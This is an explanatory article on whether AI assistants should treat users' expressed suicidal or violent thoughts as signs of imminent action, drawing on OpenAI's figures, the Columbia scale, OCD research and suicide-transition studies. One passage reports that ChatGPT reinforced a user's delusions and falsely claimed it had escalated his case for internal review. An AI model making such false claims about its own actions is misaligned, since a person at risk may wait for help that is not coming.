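# Should AI assistants treat expressed thoughts as signs of imminent action?

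## What people tell AI assistants, and what an assistant can do about it

AI assistants are computer programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that reply to typed messages in ordinary language. People ask them for help with homework, code and recipes, and some also write that they want to die, to hurt themselves or to hurt someone else. Most people who have such thoughts never act on them, but a few act soon. The companies that build assistants have to decide in advance how the programs should answer these messages.

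Suppose an assistant receives the message "I can't do this anymore" with nothing before it. The sender might be a nursing student who has just failed the same exam for the third time. She is venting, which means expressing distress to relieve it or be heard, without considering acting on the words. The sender could also be a widower who has hoped most nights for a year that he will not wake up, but has never thought of killing himself. Or it could be a woman who has decided to end her life tonight and has worked out how. She is at acute risk, meaning a raised chance of an attempt within hours or days. A revision timetable would suit the student but would be a terrible answer to the woman.

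### How many people write such messages

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to about 1.2 million people a week, as calculated in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

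OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, plans or intent. The 0.15% figure is a share of people, and it covers only explicit signs of plans or intent. If the widower said outright that he wished not to wake up, his message could count towards the 0.05%, but he should not count towards the 0.15%.

Both numbers are uncertain. OpenAI called them initial estimates and warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result significantly. The company also classified only text and reported nothing about what these users went on to do, so the post doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million were in the woman's position and how many in the student's. No newer estimates seem to have replaced these, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the same data in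 September 2026.

The figure is also not good evidence that chatbots make people suicidal, because suicidal thinking is common enough that any service with hundreds of millions of users will encounter a lot of it. Platformer cited, for comparison, a survey figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is a yearly rate for one age group in one country, so it is hard to compare with a weekly rate across all of ChatGPT's users.

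### The possible responses

An assistant and the company behind it can do many things between ignoring a message and calling an ambulance. From least to most intrusive, they run roughly like this:

1. Keep talking, as a sympathetic listener would.
2. Ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide or about hurting someone.
3. Signpost, which means giving details of a helpline or other service.
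4. Withhold dangerous details, such as instructions that would help with an attempt or an attack.
5. End the chat.
6. Send the conversation to a human reviewer.
7. Alert a relative or someone else close to the user.
8. Call the police or another emergency service.

Several of these can happen at once. The last three are forms of escalation, meaning they bring in someone besides the user and the assistant.

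Offering crisis resources is the closest thing to a common standard. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) reviewed the public policies of six developers for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups. They found that most of the developers agreed on offering these resources, as search engines have done for over a decade. Platformer objects that users can easily ignore such messages. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a phone number is no substitute for a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that a clinician and patient draw up together. They also describe Question, Persuade, Refer, a method used by crisis hotlines that teaches people without clinical training to ask directly about suicide and then steer the person towards help. One participant in their consultations wondered whether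 chatbots might take on that role.

Ending the chat is the hardest item to place on the list. It is mild in terms of privacy because it exposes the user's words to nobody. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy for Gemini in February 2026 was to redirect prompts with a high probability of self-harm or suicide to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI announced a similar measure for violence in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on seriously harming another person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). But for a user in crisis, a closed conversation can amount to abandonment, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting it off may itself be a harm.

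Human review and every step after it depend on staff and systems outside the language model, which can only produce text. That text can still include false claims that such steps are under way. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag. Adler counts these among ChatGPT's false promises. Someone at acute risk who believed such a reply might wait for help that was not coming.

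OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process, which begins with software that flags conversations. Trained staff then read them in context, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. They may dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* casts doubt on how well this works under load, describing a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages.

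OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and that adults have been able to nominate a contact of their own since May 2026. Having the feature does not guarantee an alert. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that links can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

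The police are involved mainly when the danger is to someone other than the user. OpenAI notifies them when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy, and in early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no developer that did. Minors are a partial exception. The news item *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* quotes OpenAI as saying that it would try to reach a young user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

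### How an assistant's position differs from a clinician's or a friend's

A friend who got the student's message would know that her exam was today and that she always talks like this. The friend could call her, hear her voice and drive over. A clinician would know less about her daily life but more about her history, which matters because Saltz and Leibowicz name past suicide attempts and past self-harm as the most reliable indicators of future risk. Most assistants have no access to that history, only to the user's current and earlier messages. Memory features that carry details between chats may narrow the gap. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that he wanted models to use them for this purpose.

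The assistant also does not know the user's identity or location precisely enough to direct an ambulance crew. Its developer may hold an email address and can guess the country well enough to show a local helpline, but these do not provide a verified name or street address. The conversation ends when the user closes the window, whereas a clinician can book another appointment or take the patient to a colleague in person.

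Clinicians have a duty of care, with legal rules on when to break a patient's confidence. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note, and notes that a human therapist would have had to report her but ChatGPT did not. Developers of AI assistants still largely write their own rules. Yet the lack of a duty to report may be part of why people speak so openly to chatbots. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being forced to stay in hospital, and an assistant may be the only one they tell.

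A developer's single rule applies to a million or more people every week, and the developer rarely learns what happens to them later, whereas a clinician decides about one patient at a time and often learns how the decision turned out.

### Four statistical terms

At that scale, even a small error rate affects many people. Four terms from medical statistics help describe the errors of any procedure that flags some people as about to act.

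- Sensitivity is the share of the people who will act whom the procedure flags.
- Specificity is the share of the people who will not act whom it leaves alone.
- The base rate is how common acting is among everyone the procedure looks at.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do go on to act.

A false alarm is a person the procedure flags who would not have acted, and a missed case is a person it does not flag who was about to act.

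A test can have high sensitivity and specificity but a low positive predictive value. OpenAI illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged have the disease, even though the test is right for 99% of the people who take it.

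OpenAI calls sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. Its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are actually unsafe. A careful reader can check this against the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show whether the user will act tonight. Software could therefore be excellent at recognising suicidal language and still poor at identifying users with a suicide plan.

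### The argument for treating words as an emergency

The case for reacting to an expressed thought as a sign of imminent action rests on four premises:

1. The words report a real thought of suicide or violence.
2. The thought predicts action.
3. The action is near.
4. Treating it as an emergency helps.

Each can fail while the others hold. The student isn't reporting a thought of suicide, and neither is a novelist writing dialogue or someone quoting a song lyric. People can also deny suicidal thoughts they are having. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who told a chatbot that he was a student doing research and was not suicidal while he was actively thinking about suicide.

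The widower does have the thought, but it is uncertain whether thoughts like his lead to action. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. An argument for intervening must also show separately that the danger is near, because a risk spread over two years is a weak reason to send someone to the door tonight. Risk can also change quickly, as people move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation.

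For the woman who has a plan, the only remaining question is whether an emergency response would help. It might save her life, but people who had been through emergency intervention told Saltz and Leibowicz that it can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Experts do not fully agree even on what an assistant should write back. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

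Each premise depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of such messages report a real thought, a tenth of those people will ever act on it, and a tenth of that group will act this week. One in 200 emergency responses would then reach someone about to act, and that figure doesn't account for whether the response works.

That alone doesn't justify doing nothing, because missing one death may be far worse than raising 199 needless alarms, depending on how an alarm affects the people who get one. The milder responses also rest on much weaker assumptions. Asking the widower whether he is thinking of suicide makes sense as soon as there is a fair chance that his thought is real, regardless of what he does later. With threats against other people, the last premise changes, because the emergency response is meant to help someone other than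 the user and may leave the user worse off.

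## Venting, ideation, intent and plan

Whether the words report a real thought of suicide or violence depends on what the sender is doing with them. A sentence can do at least four things:

- Use an idiom. "This commute makes me want to die" means that the commute is bad.
- Express a feeling. "I can't do this anymore" conveys exhaustion or despair and leaves open what "this" is.
- Report a thought. "I keep thinking about being dead" describes what has been going through the sender's mind.
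- Announce an intention. "I'm going to do it on Friday" is about a future act.

The idiom expresses no thought of suicide, but the last two sentences do. The feeling could occur with or without such thoughts, as it does in the student and the woman who has chosen tonight.

Wording alone often fails to separate venting, ideation, intent and plan. Someone who has just emailed the wrong person may say "I want to die" as an idiom, while a widower who says it may be reporting a real thought. "I'm going to kill my brother" is phrased as a statement of intent but usually expresses annoyance. A sentence can also be both a joke and a report, since some people joke about a real thought because a joke is easier to take back.

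### The Columbia scale

Clinicians have long had to draw these lines, and many of them use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), an interview with set questions. County of Monterey's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent* reproduces the full form. The interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead or not to wake up, and then whether they have had any thoughts of killing themselves. If the answer to the second question is yes, three more follow, about method, intention and plan. The answers sort suicidal thoughts into five grades, each of which has an invented example here:

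1. A wish to be dead: "Most nights I hope I won't wake up." The widower is at this grade. This is passive ideation, because he wishes to be dead but has no thought of killing himself.
2. Non-specific active thoughts: "I've been thinking about killing myself." Active ideation starts here. The person thinks about the act, but not about a way of doing it, and has no intent or plan.
3. Active ideation with a method but no intent: "I've thought about how I'd do it, but I never would." The method is still a general idea, without a time or place.
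4. Active ideation with some intent but no specific plan: "I think about it every day, and I'm starting to believe I'll do it." Any degree of intention is enough.
5. Active ideation with a specific plan and some intent: "It'll be Friday, when the others are away. I've worked out how." The woman who has chosen tonight is at this grade, and she would be even if she had settled only some of the details.

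The student has no grade at all unless she answers yes to one of the first two questions.

The interviewer then rates the intensity of the worst thoughts: how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can stop them, what has deterred the person from acting, and the reasons for the thoughts. A separate part of the form covers behaviour, including past attempts and preparatory acts, which must go beyond saying or thinking something. Examples of preparatory acts are giving away possessions and writing a note.

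The grades help predict later behaviour. *The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Supporting Evidence* (Columbia Lighthouse Project, 2022) lists an analysis of drug trials by Greist and colleagues in which the odds of a later suicide attempt rose with every grade. Compared with people without suicidal thoughts, the odds were about 6 times as high at the first grade and about 26 times as high at the fifth. These figures include attempts that the person or someone else stopped.

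### Where the grades overlap

The five grades combine, on one scale, how strongly a person intends to act and how detailed the person's plan is. Suppose someone writes, "I have it all planned, and knowing that I could is what gets me through the day. I won't do it." The plan is too specific for grade three, and grade five requires some intent, so the definitions leave no obvious place for this person.

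Researchers also group the scale's grades differently. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, a study with 1,650 participants, classes grade two as passive ideation, although it is active ideation on the scale. The same study counts anyone with a method, intention or plan as high risk. In *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, which tested a Korean questionnaire, high risk starts at grade four. Someone who has thought about a method but has no intent would therefore be classed as high risk in the first study but not the second.

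Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, based a simpler scheme on the C-SSRS for grading Reddit posts, with four tiers called Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. Thinking about a specific method puts a post in the Behavior tier, even if the person has done nothing yet. This matters because each tier corresponds to a response. An Ideation post calls for a direct conversation, safety planning and a follow-up appointment, while a Behavior post calls for prompt evaluation and steps to keep the person away from the means.

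For venting, the most important boundary is the lowest one, between distress and a wish to be dead. Krishnan and colleagues put both in their Ideation tier, which includes hopelessness and "significant distress" as well as passive ideation, so the student on a bad evening could share a tier with the widower. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the text of a post is not enough to tell distress from passive ideation.

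### How far trained raters agree

Trained raters nonetheless agree well. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Among the studies that the Columbia Lighthouse Project lists, Kilincaslan and colleagues found a kappa of 0.88 for the worst recent ideation and 0.92 for the worst ever, in 213 Turkish adolescents. Kerr and colleagues found kappas of 0.88 and 0.91 when raters sorted acts into categories such as attempts, interrupted attempts and preparation. In a study by Krishnan and colleagues, three psychiatrists independently graded the same 20 posts. Each pair disagreed on two or three, and never by more than one tier.

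An assistant's task is harder than these figures suggest. The raters in the interview studies had answers to direct questions, while an assistant that has asked nothing has only what the user chose to write. Krishnan and colleagues took all their posts from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people in crisis, where few readers would wonder whether "I want to die" is a figure of speech. They also left out posts that were too short to judge, which might well have included "I can't do this anymore" with nothing before it.

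For a second test, a clinician wrote 450 single sentences in ten categories and deliberately made the 45 sentences in one category undecidable. Krishnan and colleagues excluded those 45 before scoring the models. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but an assistant still has to respond to a message that has no right answer.

Raters who agree can also be wrong together, if the author has a plan that the post leaves out.

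### Intrusive thoughts

Suppose a new father writes that he keeps picturing himself hurting his baby, and that he no longer dares to bathe her alone. The thought horrifies him, and he is trying to keep it from coming true. This is an intrusive thought, an unwanted thought that frightens or repels the person who has it. A quick reader could mistake it for a sign of danger. Such thoughts are typical of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have recurring unwanted thoughts and often feel driven to repeat acts, such as checking, to relieve the anxiety.

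NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, says that nearly everyone has a thought like this now and then, and it advises clinicians to tell distressed patients so. Many people shrug the thought off, but someone with OCD tends to treat it as important. Shafran, Thordarson and Rachman (1996), in *Thought-action fusion in obsessive compulsive disorder*, described two beliefs that may explain why. One is that thinking about a terrible event makes it more likely, and the other is that having the thought is morally as bad as acting on it. They measured both beliefs with a questionnaire they wrote and found higher scores among people with obsessions, especially for the belief that thinking about harm to others makes it more likely. Veale, in *Cognitive–behavioural therapy for obsessive–compulsive disorder*, describes how a patient who thinks of harming someone concludes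 that they will do it, or that they may already have done it.

If an assistant answers the father with a warning about his daughter's safety, the warning seems to reflect the same conclusion, but it can rest on a different inference. The father believes that having the thought makes the act more likely. A developer who designs the assistant to give such warnings needs only to believe that the thought is a sign of the act, as smoke is a sign of fire without causing it. The developer's inference can be sound, and the odds ratios for the Columbia grades give it some support for suicidal thoughts.

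Treating thoughts as signs of imminent action has much less support when the thoughts are obsessional. In *Risk assessment and management in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Veale, Freeston and colleagues (2009) warn that patients with such thoughts may go through lengthy or inappropriate risk assessments. *Risk and professionalism*, Bouch's (2009) editorial about their article, relays their statement that there are no recorded cases of a person with OCD carrying out an obsession. A study that followed patients for years would be stronger evidence, and if a patient did act, clinicians might decide the diagnosis had been wrong. Still, OCD is common, and violent thoughts are a common form of it, so the lack of any recorded case is some evidence that people don't act on these thoughts.

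So the assistant does repeat the father's error in the way that matters to him, because he would probably take its alarm as proof that he is dangerous. When this happens in a clinic, Veale and colleagues call it the "transmission of obsessional worries from the patient to the clinician". NICE's guideline warns that intrusive aggressive and death-related thoughts "are often misinterpreted as indicating risk", and advises clinicians who are unsure to consult a specialist in OCD. *Risk Assessment in OCD*, a page by the patients' charity OCD-UK, tells readers that very occasionally they will meet a professional who can't tell OCD from intent, and offers a printout citing the guideline for them to take to the appointment.

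Telling the father that he is safe can also backfire. Bouch imagines a patient who works with children and asks whether the clinician is 100% confident that the thoughts are obsessional. A clinician could not honestly say yes, and any relief from that answer would be unlikely to last. NICE advises relatives to become less involved when a patient seeks reassurance, but an assistant is available all night and could repeat the same reassurance many times. The assistant would do better to explain once what intrusive thoughts are and mention that OCD is treatable.

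An assistant should not be relaxed about every such thought. Psychosis after childbirth can also bring thoughts of killing a baby, and it is a medical emergency. A father who calmly wrote that his daughter would be better off dead, or that a voice had told him to act, would need a very different answer. People with OCD can also be suicidal. The International OCD Foundation's *Obsessive Compulsive Disorder and Suicidality* cites preliminary evidence that their risk of suicide is higher than researchers used to think, and NICE advises clinicians to assess this risk in everyone with OCD, especially those who are also depressed.

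The belief that thoughts lead to acts may also contain some truth when the act is within a person's control. Gjelsvik, Kappelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Thought–Action Fusion in Individuals with a History of Recurrent Depression*, point to evidence that people who imagine themselves voting are more likely to vote. They surveyed 361 adults and found that those with a history of depression were more inclined than healthy people to believe that thinking about killing themselves made them more likely to do it. It is unknown whether this belief is ever correct about suicide. They suggest that it could lead to action by making people feel a duty to stop being a burden, but they call this entirely hypothetical.

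The Columbia form is a poor guide to obsessions. Thoughts that come many times a day and that the person can't stop get the top scores for intensity, and obsessions are often like that. The form has no question about whether the thought horrifies the person.

### Long-standing thoughts, self-injury and writing about others

Some people have lived with suicidal thoughts for years. Gjelsvik and colleagues note that the thoughts are fleeting for some and persistent for others, and that the distress they cause varies a lot, even among people with severe recurrent depression. Trying to suppress the thoughts may help them persist, since Pettit and colleagues found that suppression made them more severe over time.

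If the widower writes tonight that he hopes not to wake up, his message is little evidence that tonight differs from the three hundred nights before it. A first mention of a method would be evidence that it does. To allow this kind of comparison, the Columbia interviewer asks separately about the past month and about the time when the person felt most suicidal. But a long history of such thoughts doesn't prove that someone is safe. King and colleagues' study of 2,104 adolescents, which the Columbia Lighthouse Project lists, found that those whose worst-ever thoughts had been more severe were more likely to attempt suicide within three months. When someone says "I've felt like this for years," an assistant has reason to doubt that tonight is an emergency, but that isn't a reason to stop asking.

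Some people injure themselves without any wish to die, often to relieve unbearable feelings. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish this from suicidal behaviour, but note that the two often occur in the same people and that AI systems have difficulty telling the intentions apart. The distinction is narrow even in an interview, because the Columbia form counts an act as an attempt if the person had any wish to die as a result of it. The interviewer therefore asks whether they wanted to die "even a little".

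Clinicians miss this too. Brown and colleagues compared the scale with ordinary clinical assessment in 250 psychiatric emergency patients and found that the ordinary assessment had missed or misclassified 18% of those who had attempted suicide in the past week. Self-injury without intent to die is not a suicide attempt, but it does signal longer-term risk. Among 473 emergency patients aged 15 to 24, Horwitz and colleagues found that those who reported it had about three times the odds of a later attempt. A user who writes "I hurt myself last night, but I wasn't trying to die" may need medical care and a conversation about what happened, but is not necessarily about to attempt suicide.

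Many messages about suicide are not about the sender. Even in r/SuicideWatch, Krishnan and colleagues placed 127 of their 516 posts in the Indicator tier, which covers people who are worried about someone else, sharing resources or discussing suicide in general. They chose posts to fill out the tiers, so this share doesn't estimate how common such posts are. AI assistants also get messages about suicide from novelists, students and nurses.

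A person frightened for a friend needs advice on how to ask that friend about suicide. An assistant that responds as if the sender were suicidal and gives them a helpline number has misread the situation, although many helplines also take calls from worried friends. People sometimes falsely say they are asking for fiction or research, as Django Ellenhorn did when he posed as a student while thinking about suicide. The most useful clue is often whether the question fits the stated purpose. A novelist may need to know how a widow would talk to her sister on her last evening, but hardly ever needs exact quantities.

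### Four hard examples

In each of these messages, one further fact would change the reading.

Someone who writes "I'm not going to do anything, I just want it to stop" is denying intent, but the rest of the message depends on what "it" means. If "it" is a migraine that has lasted three days, the sender is venting. If "it" is being alive, the sender is at grade one or higher, and the assistant should ask whether they have thought about killing themselves. Lindh and colleagues followed 804 adults and found that the reasons people gave for their thoughts did not clearly predict attempts, although the form treats wanting to stop the pain as a sign of higher risk than wanting attention or revenge. Attempts were predicted, but only weakly, by how often the thoughts came, how long they lasted, how controllable they were and what held the person back.

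Someone who writes "I'm scared I'm going to kill myself" could be describing an obsession, or could have some intent and be fighting it. To tell which, the assistant needs to find out whether any part of the sender wants to die. Someone with an obsession will typically answer that they want to live and can't understand why the thought keeps coming. An answer like "Part of me does, and it's getting stronger" would be grade four. A person with OCD and depression can have both the obsession and the intent, so a history of OCD doesn't rule out intent.

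The student might write, "If I fail this exam again I'm going to kill myself." Most people who say this are using an idiom. Read literally, though, it is a conditional intention with a date, because she knows when the results are due. The assistant doesn't yet know what she imagines happening after she fails. If she complains about the resit fee, she expects to be around to pay it. If she has stopped making plans beyond results day, the assistant should ask her directly about suicide.

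Software that searches for suicidal language would not flag the message "I've found someone to take the dog." But giving away something precious can be a preparatory act, and none of the other three senders reports one. How to read the message depends on why the dog needs a new home. A landlord who bans pets would be an ordinary explanation. If there is no explanation, and the sender was in despair last week and is calm today, this may be the most worrying message of the four.

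### Whether venting can hide intent

A sceptic could object that nobody else can tell whether a person is only venting, and that people with a plan have good reasons to claim they are only venting. The objection has some force. People may fear being kept in hospital, and some who deny having suicidal thoughts die shortly afterwards. The instructions on the Columbia form also allow an interviewer to infer intent despite a denial, for instance when someone says they did not want to die but believed that what they did could kill them.

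That instruction, however, concerns something the person has already done. If the assistant applied it to words alone, it would treat "yes, I'm thinking about suicide" as a sign of danger and "no, I'm just fed up" as a sign of concealment. Nothing the student could say would lower its estimate of the risk, and it would have to treat everyone who complains as being at acute risk. It would be asking for the same impossible certainty as the patient who wants to be 100% sure.

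Venting is better treated as a first guess that the assistant can check by asking. Brent and colleagues' study of 334 adolescents with treatment-resistant depression suggests how much systematic checking can add. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project, the researchers detected suicidal events in 20.8% of patients when they monitored systematically, against 8.8% otherwise, and self-injury without suicidal intent in 17.6%, against 2.2%. Some people who seem to be hiding something may therefore just not have been asked about it. People who still deny a plan when asked are a harder problem, because an act such as rehoming a dog can be better evidence than anything they say.

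## Why most suicidal thoughts are not acted on

Suppose an assistant asks the widower what he meant, and he confirms that most nights he hopes not to wake up. He is reporting a real thought, so the case for treating it as an emergency now depends on the second premise, that such thoughts predict action. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking large numbers of people whether they have thought about suicide and whether they have attempted it. Most people who have thought about it have not attempted it, although the share who have attempted it varies widely between surveys.

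### How many people go from thought to attempt

The broadest figures come from the World Health Organization's World Mental Health surveys, in which interviewers asked people at home whether they had ever seriously thought about suicide, planned it or attempted it. Results published in 2008 covered 84,850 adults in 17 countries, of whom 9.2% had seriously thought about suicide at some time in their lives and 2.7% had attempted it. A later analysis of 108,705 adults in 21 countries covered only the previous 12 months. *Suicidal transition rates and their predictors in the adult general population* (Jollant and Leon, 2024) pooled seven French telephone surveys from 2000 to 2021, with a total of 133,827 people.

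All of these rely on people's memories. The Netherlands Mental Health Survey and Incidence Study instead interviewed 4,848 adults three times over three years, so the researchers could record suicidal thoughts first and then see what followed.

| People with suicidal thoughts | Period | Share who attempted suicide | Share among those with a plan | Share among those without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
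| Adults in 17 countries | Lifetime | 29.0% | 56.0% | 15.4% |
| Adults in 10 richer countries | Past year | 15.1% | 32.6% | 8.0% |
| Adults in 11 poorer countries | Past year | 20.2% | 41.8% | 9.0% |
| French adults aged 18 to 75 | Past year | 7.7% | – | – |
| Dutch adults | Two years after reporting the thoughts | 7.4% | – | – |

Most people with suicidal thoughts therefore never act on them, but more than half of those who had ever made a plan had also made an attempt. The hypothetical calculation in which one emergency response in 200 was well aimed assumed that a tenth of people with suicidal thoughts attempt suicide in their lifetime. With the actual figure of 29%, about one response in 70 would be well aimed.

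The widower may not be counted in these figures, because he could truthfully answer no to the interviewers' question. The rates are for people at least one level above him on the Columbia scale.

*Identifying differences between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone* (Chan, Wodchis and colleagues, 2025) used data from 14,708 people in Ontario aged 15 and over who took part in Canadian health surveys in 2002 and 2012. In the year before they were surveyed, 2.1% had had suicidal thoughts alone, and 0.5% had had thoughts together with a plan or an attempt. About one in five of the people with suicidal thoughts had therefore planned or attempted suicide, and because this includes people who only made a plan, the share who attempted it was smaller. Interviewers asked about suicide only if people said they had felt sad, empty or depressed for two weeks, so the figures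 leave out anyone who had suicidal thoughts without such a period.

Far fewer people die by suicide than attempt it. In France in 2021, 4.2% of adults reported suicidal thoughts in the past year and 0.5% reported an attempt, while 0.013% of the population died by suicide. Jollant and Leon cite a meta-analysis of 71 studies in which the positive predictive value of suicidal thoughts for death by suicide was between 0.3% and 3.9%.

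### Why the rates differ so much

*The rate of transition to a suicide attempt* (Haregu, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of people outside clinical care and found that from 2.6% to 37% of those with suicidal thoughts went on to an attempt. The studies followed people for one to 25 years, and Haregu and colleagues concluded that they could not sensibly average the results.

Length of time explains some of the spread, since people have longer to act in a lifetime than in a year. But Jollant and Leon list one American rate of 15.7% over a single year and another of 10.3% over 13 years, so time can't explain all of it. Memory probably matters too. A man of 50 may have forgotten that he thought about suicide for a week when he was 19, but he is unlikely to have forgotten an attempt. People who forget are missing from the count of those who had suicidal thoughts, but the count of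 those who made an attempt stays the same, which makes the lifetime rate too high.

The wording of the question also affects how many people report suicidal thoughts, and therefore the share of them who are found to act. French interviewers asked people whether they had "thought about suicide", without the word "seriously", and 4.7% said they had in the past year, compared with 2.0% in the richer countries of the international surveys. The looser question presumably picks up more passing thoughts, fewer of which lead to action. Small changes in the answers can also change that share a lot. It ranged from 4.5% in 2005 to 11.9% in 2014, and part of the rise by 2010 came from fewer people reporting thoughts. Jollant and Leon doubt that the swings reflect real changes in how often people act.

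The rate also depends on whom the researchers studied. In France, it was 13.8% for people aged 18 to 25 and 4.8% for those aged 56 to 75. It can be much higher among psychiatric patients. Jelaga and Belous (2026), in *Phenotypes and trajectories of suicidality in borderline personality disorder*, cite lifetime figures of about 80% for suicidal thoughts and 52% for attempts among adults with this disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships. If nearly everyone who attempted suicide had also had suicidal thoughts, about two in three of those with the thoughts had acted on them.

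Chan and colleagues found that 65% of people with suicidal thoughts had not talked to any professional about their mental health in the past year, even though the survey counted religious advisers, massage therapists and yoga teachers as professionals. The figure was 81% among people with thoughts alone and 29% among those with a plan or an attempt. An attempt may itself bring someone to a doctor, so these figures don't show that people with plans are keener to get help. But clinicians see a disproportionate share of people who have made a plan or an attempt, and could easily come to think of suicidal thoughts as a short step from an attempt. An assistant probably hears from a wider range of people, including some of the 29% with a plan or an attempt who have not talked to a professional.

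### Three theories of what turns a thought into an attempt

If most people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt, an attempt must require something besides the thought. The ideation-to-action framework starts from this point and holds that having suicidal thoughts and acting on them have different causes and predictors. Its three main theories differ on how the thoughts begin, but all include capability, the ability to go through with an attempt.

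Thomas Joiner, an American psychologist, proposed the first of them, the interpersonal theory, in 2005. It starts from two painful beliefs, that one does not belong anywhere and that one is a burden to others. Either belief can make a person wish to be dead. Someone who holds both, and has no hope that either will change, comes to want to kill themselves. According to Joiner, most people in that state still do not make an attempt, because they are afraid of dying and of pain. They become capable of an attempt when painful or frightening experiences, such as earlier attempts, self-injury or violence, wear that fear down. In the theory, a serious attempt requires both the desire and this capability.

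The widower may well feel that he has belonged nowhere since his wife died. But if his daughter depends on him to look after her children, he is less likely to think that she would be better off without him. The theory would then predict that he keeps wishing he were dead without wanting to kill himself.

Rory O'Connor's integrated motivational-volitional model, published in 2011, has three phases. The first is the background of vulnerability and life events. In the second, a person feels defeated or humiliated, then trapped, and begins to think of suicide as a way out. The student may feel defeated by her exam, but she will not feel trapped as long as she can see another route into nursing or something else she would like to do. In the third, the person may go from thinking about suicide to attempting it. Whether this happens depends partly on capability in Joiner's sense, but also on access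 to means, knowing someone who has attempted suicide or died by it, having a worked-out plan, acting on impulse, picturing one's own death vividly and having made an attempt before.

David Klonsky and Alexis May published their three-step theory in 2015. It runs as follows:

1. A person who is in pain, physical or psychological, and has no hope that it will ease starts to think about suicide. Neither condition is enough by itself, because someone who expects the pain to pass has a reason to wait for that.
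2. The thoughts become strong if the pain outweighs the person's connections to life, such as family, friends, work or a sense of purpose. Otherwise they stay passive or mild.
3. Strong thoughts lead to an attempt only if the person is capable of one.

Klonsky and May also widened the idea of capability to include three kinds. Dispositional capability is what a person is born with, such as a low sensitivity to pain. Acquired capability comes from experience, as in Joiner's theory. Practical capability is knowledge of a method and access to the means. *Suicide capability within the ideation-to-action framework* (Bayliss, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence under the same three headings. Practical capability is the easiest for other people to change, which is why limiting access to means can prevent deaths even when it doesn't relieve despair.

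If any of these theories is right, a person's distress can differ widely from their ability to act on suicidal thoughts. One user might write pages of despair every night but be far too frightened of dying to make an attempt. Another, who survived an attempt a year ago, might send only two flat sentences. An assistant that judged risk by the amount of distress in a message would overestimate the first user's risk and underestimate the second's. It would also learn little about a user's ability to act unless the user mentioned an earlier attempt or access to means, or the assistant asked.

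### What separates people who attempt from people who only think

Depression is strongly linked to suicide, but it hardly distinguishes people who act on suicidal thoughts from people who only have them. In the richer countries of the 17-country survey, having had a mood disorder such as depression multiplied the odds of a first suicide attempt by 5.9. Among people who had already had suicidal thoughts, it multiplied the odds by just 1.3. In the poorer countries, the corresponding figures were 4.7 and 1.0, where 1.0 means no difference in the odds.

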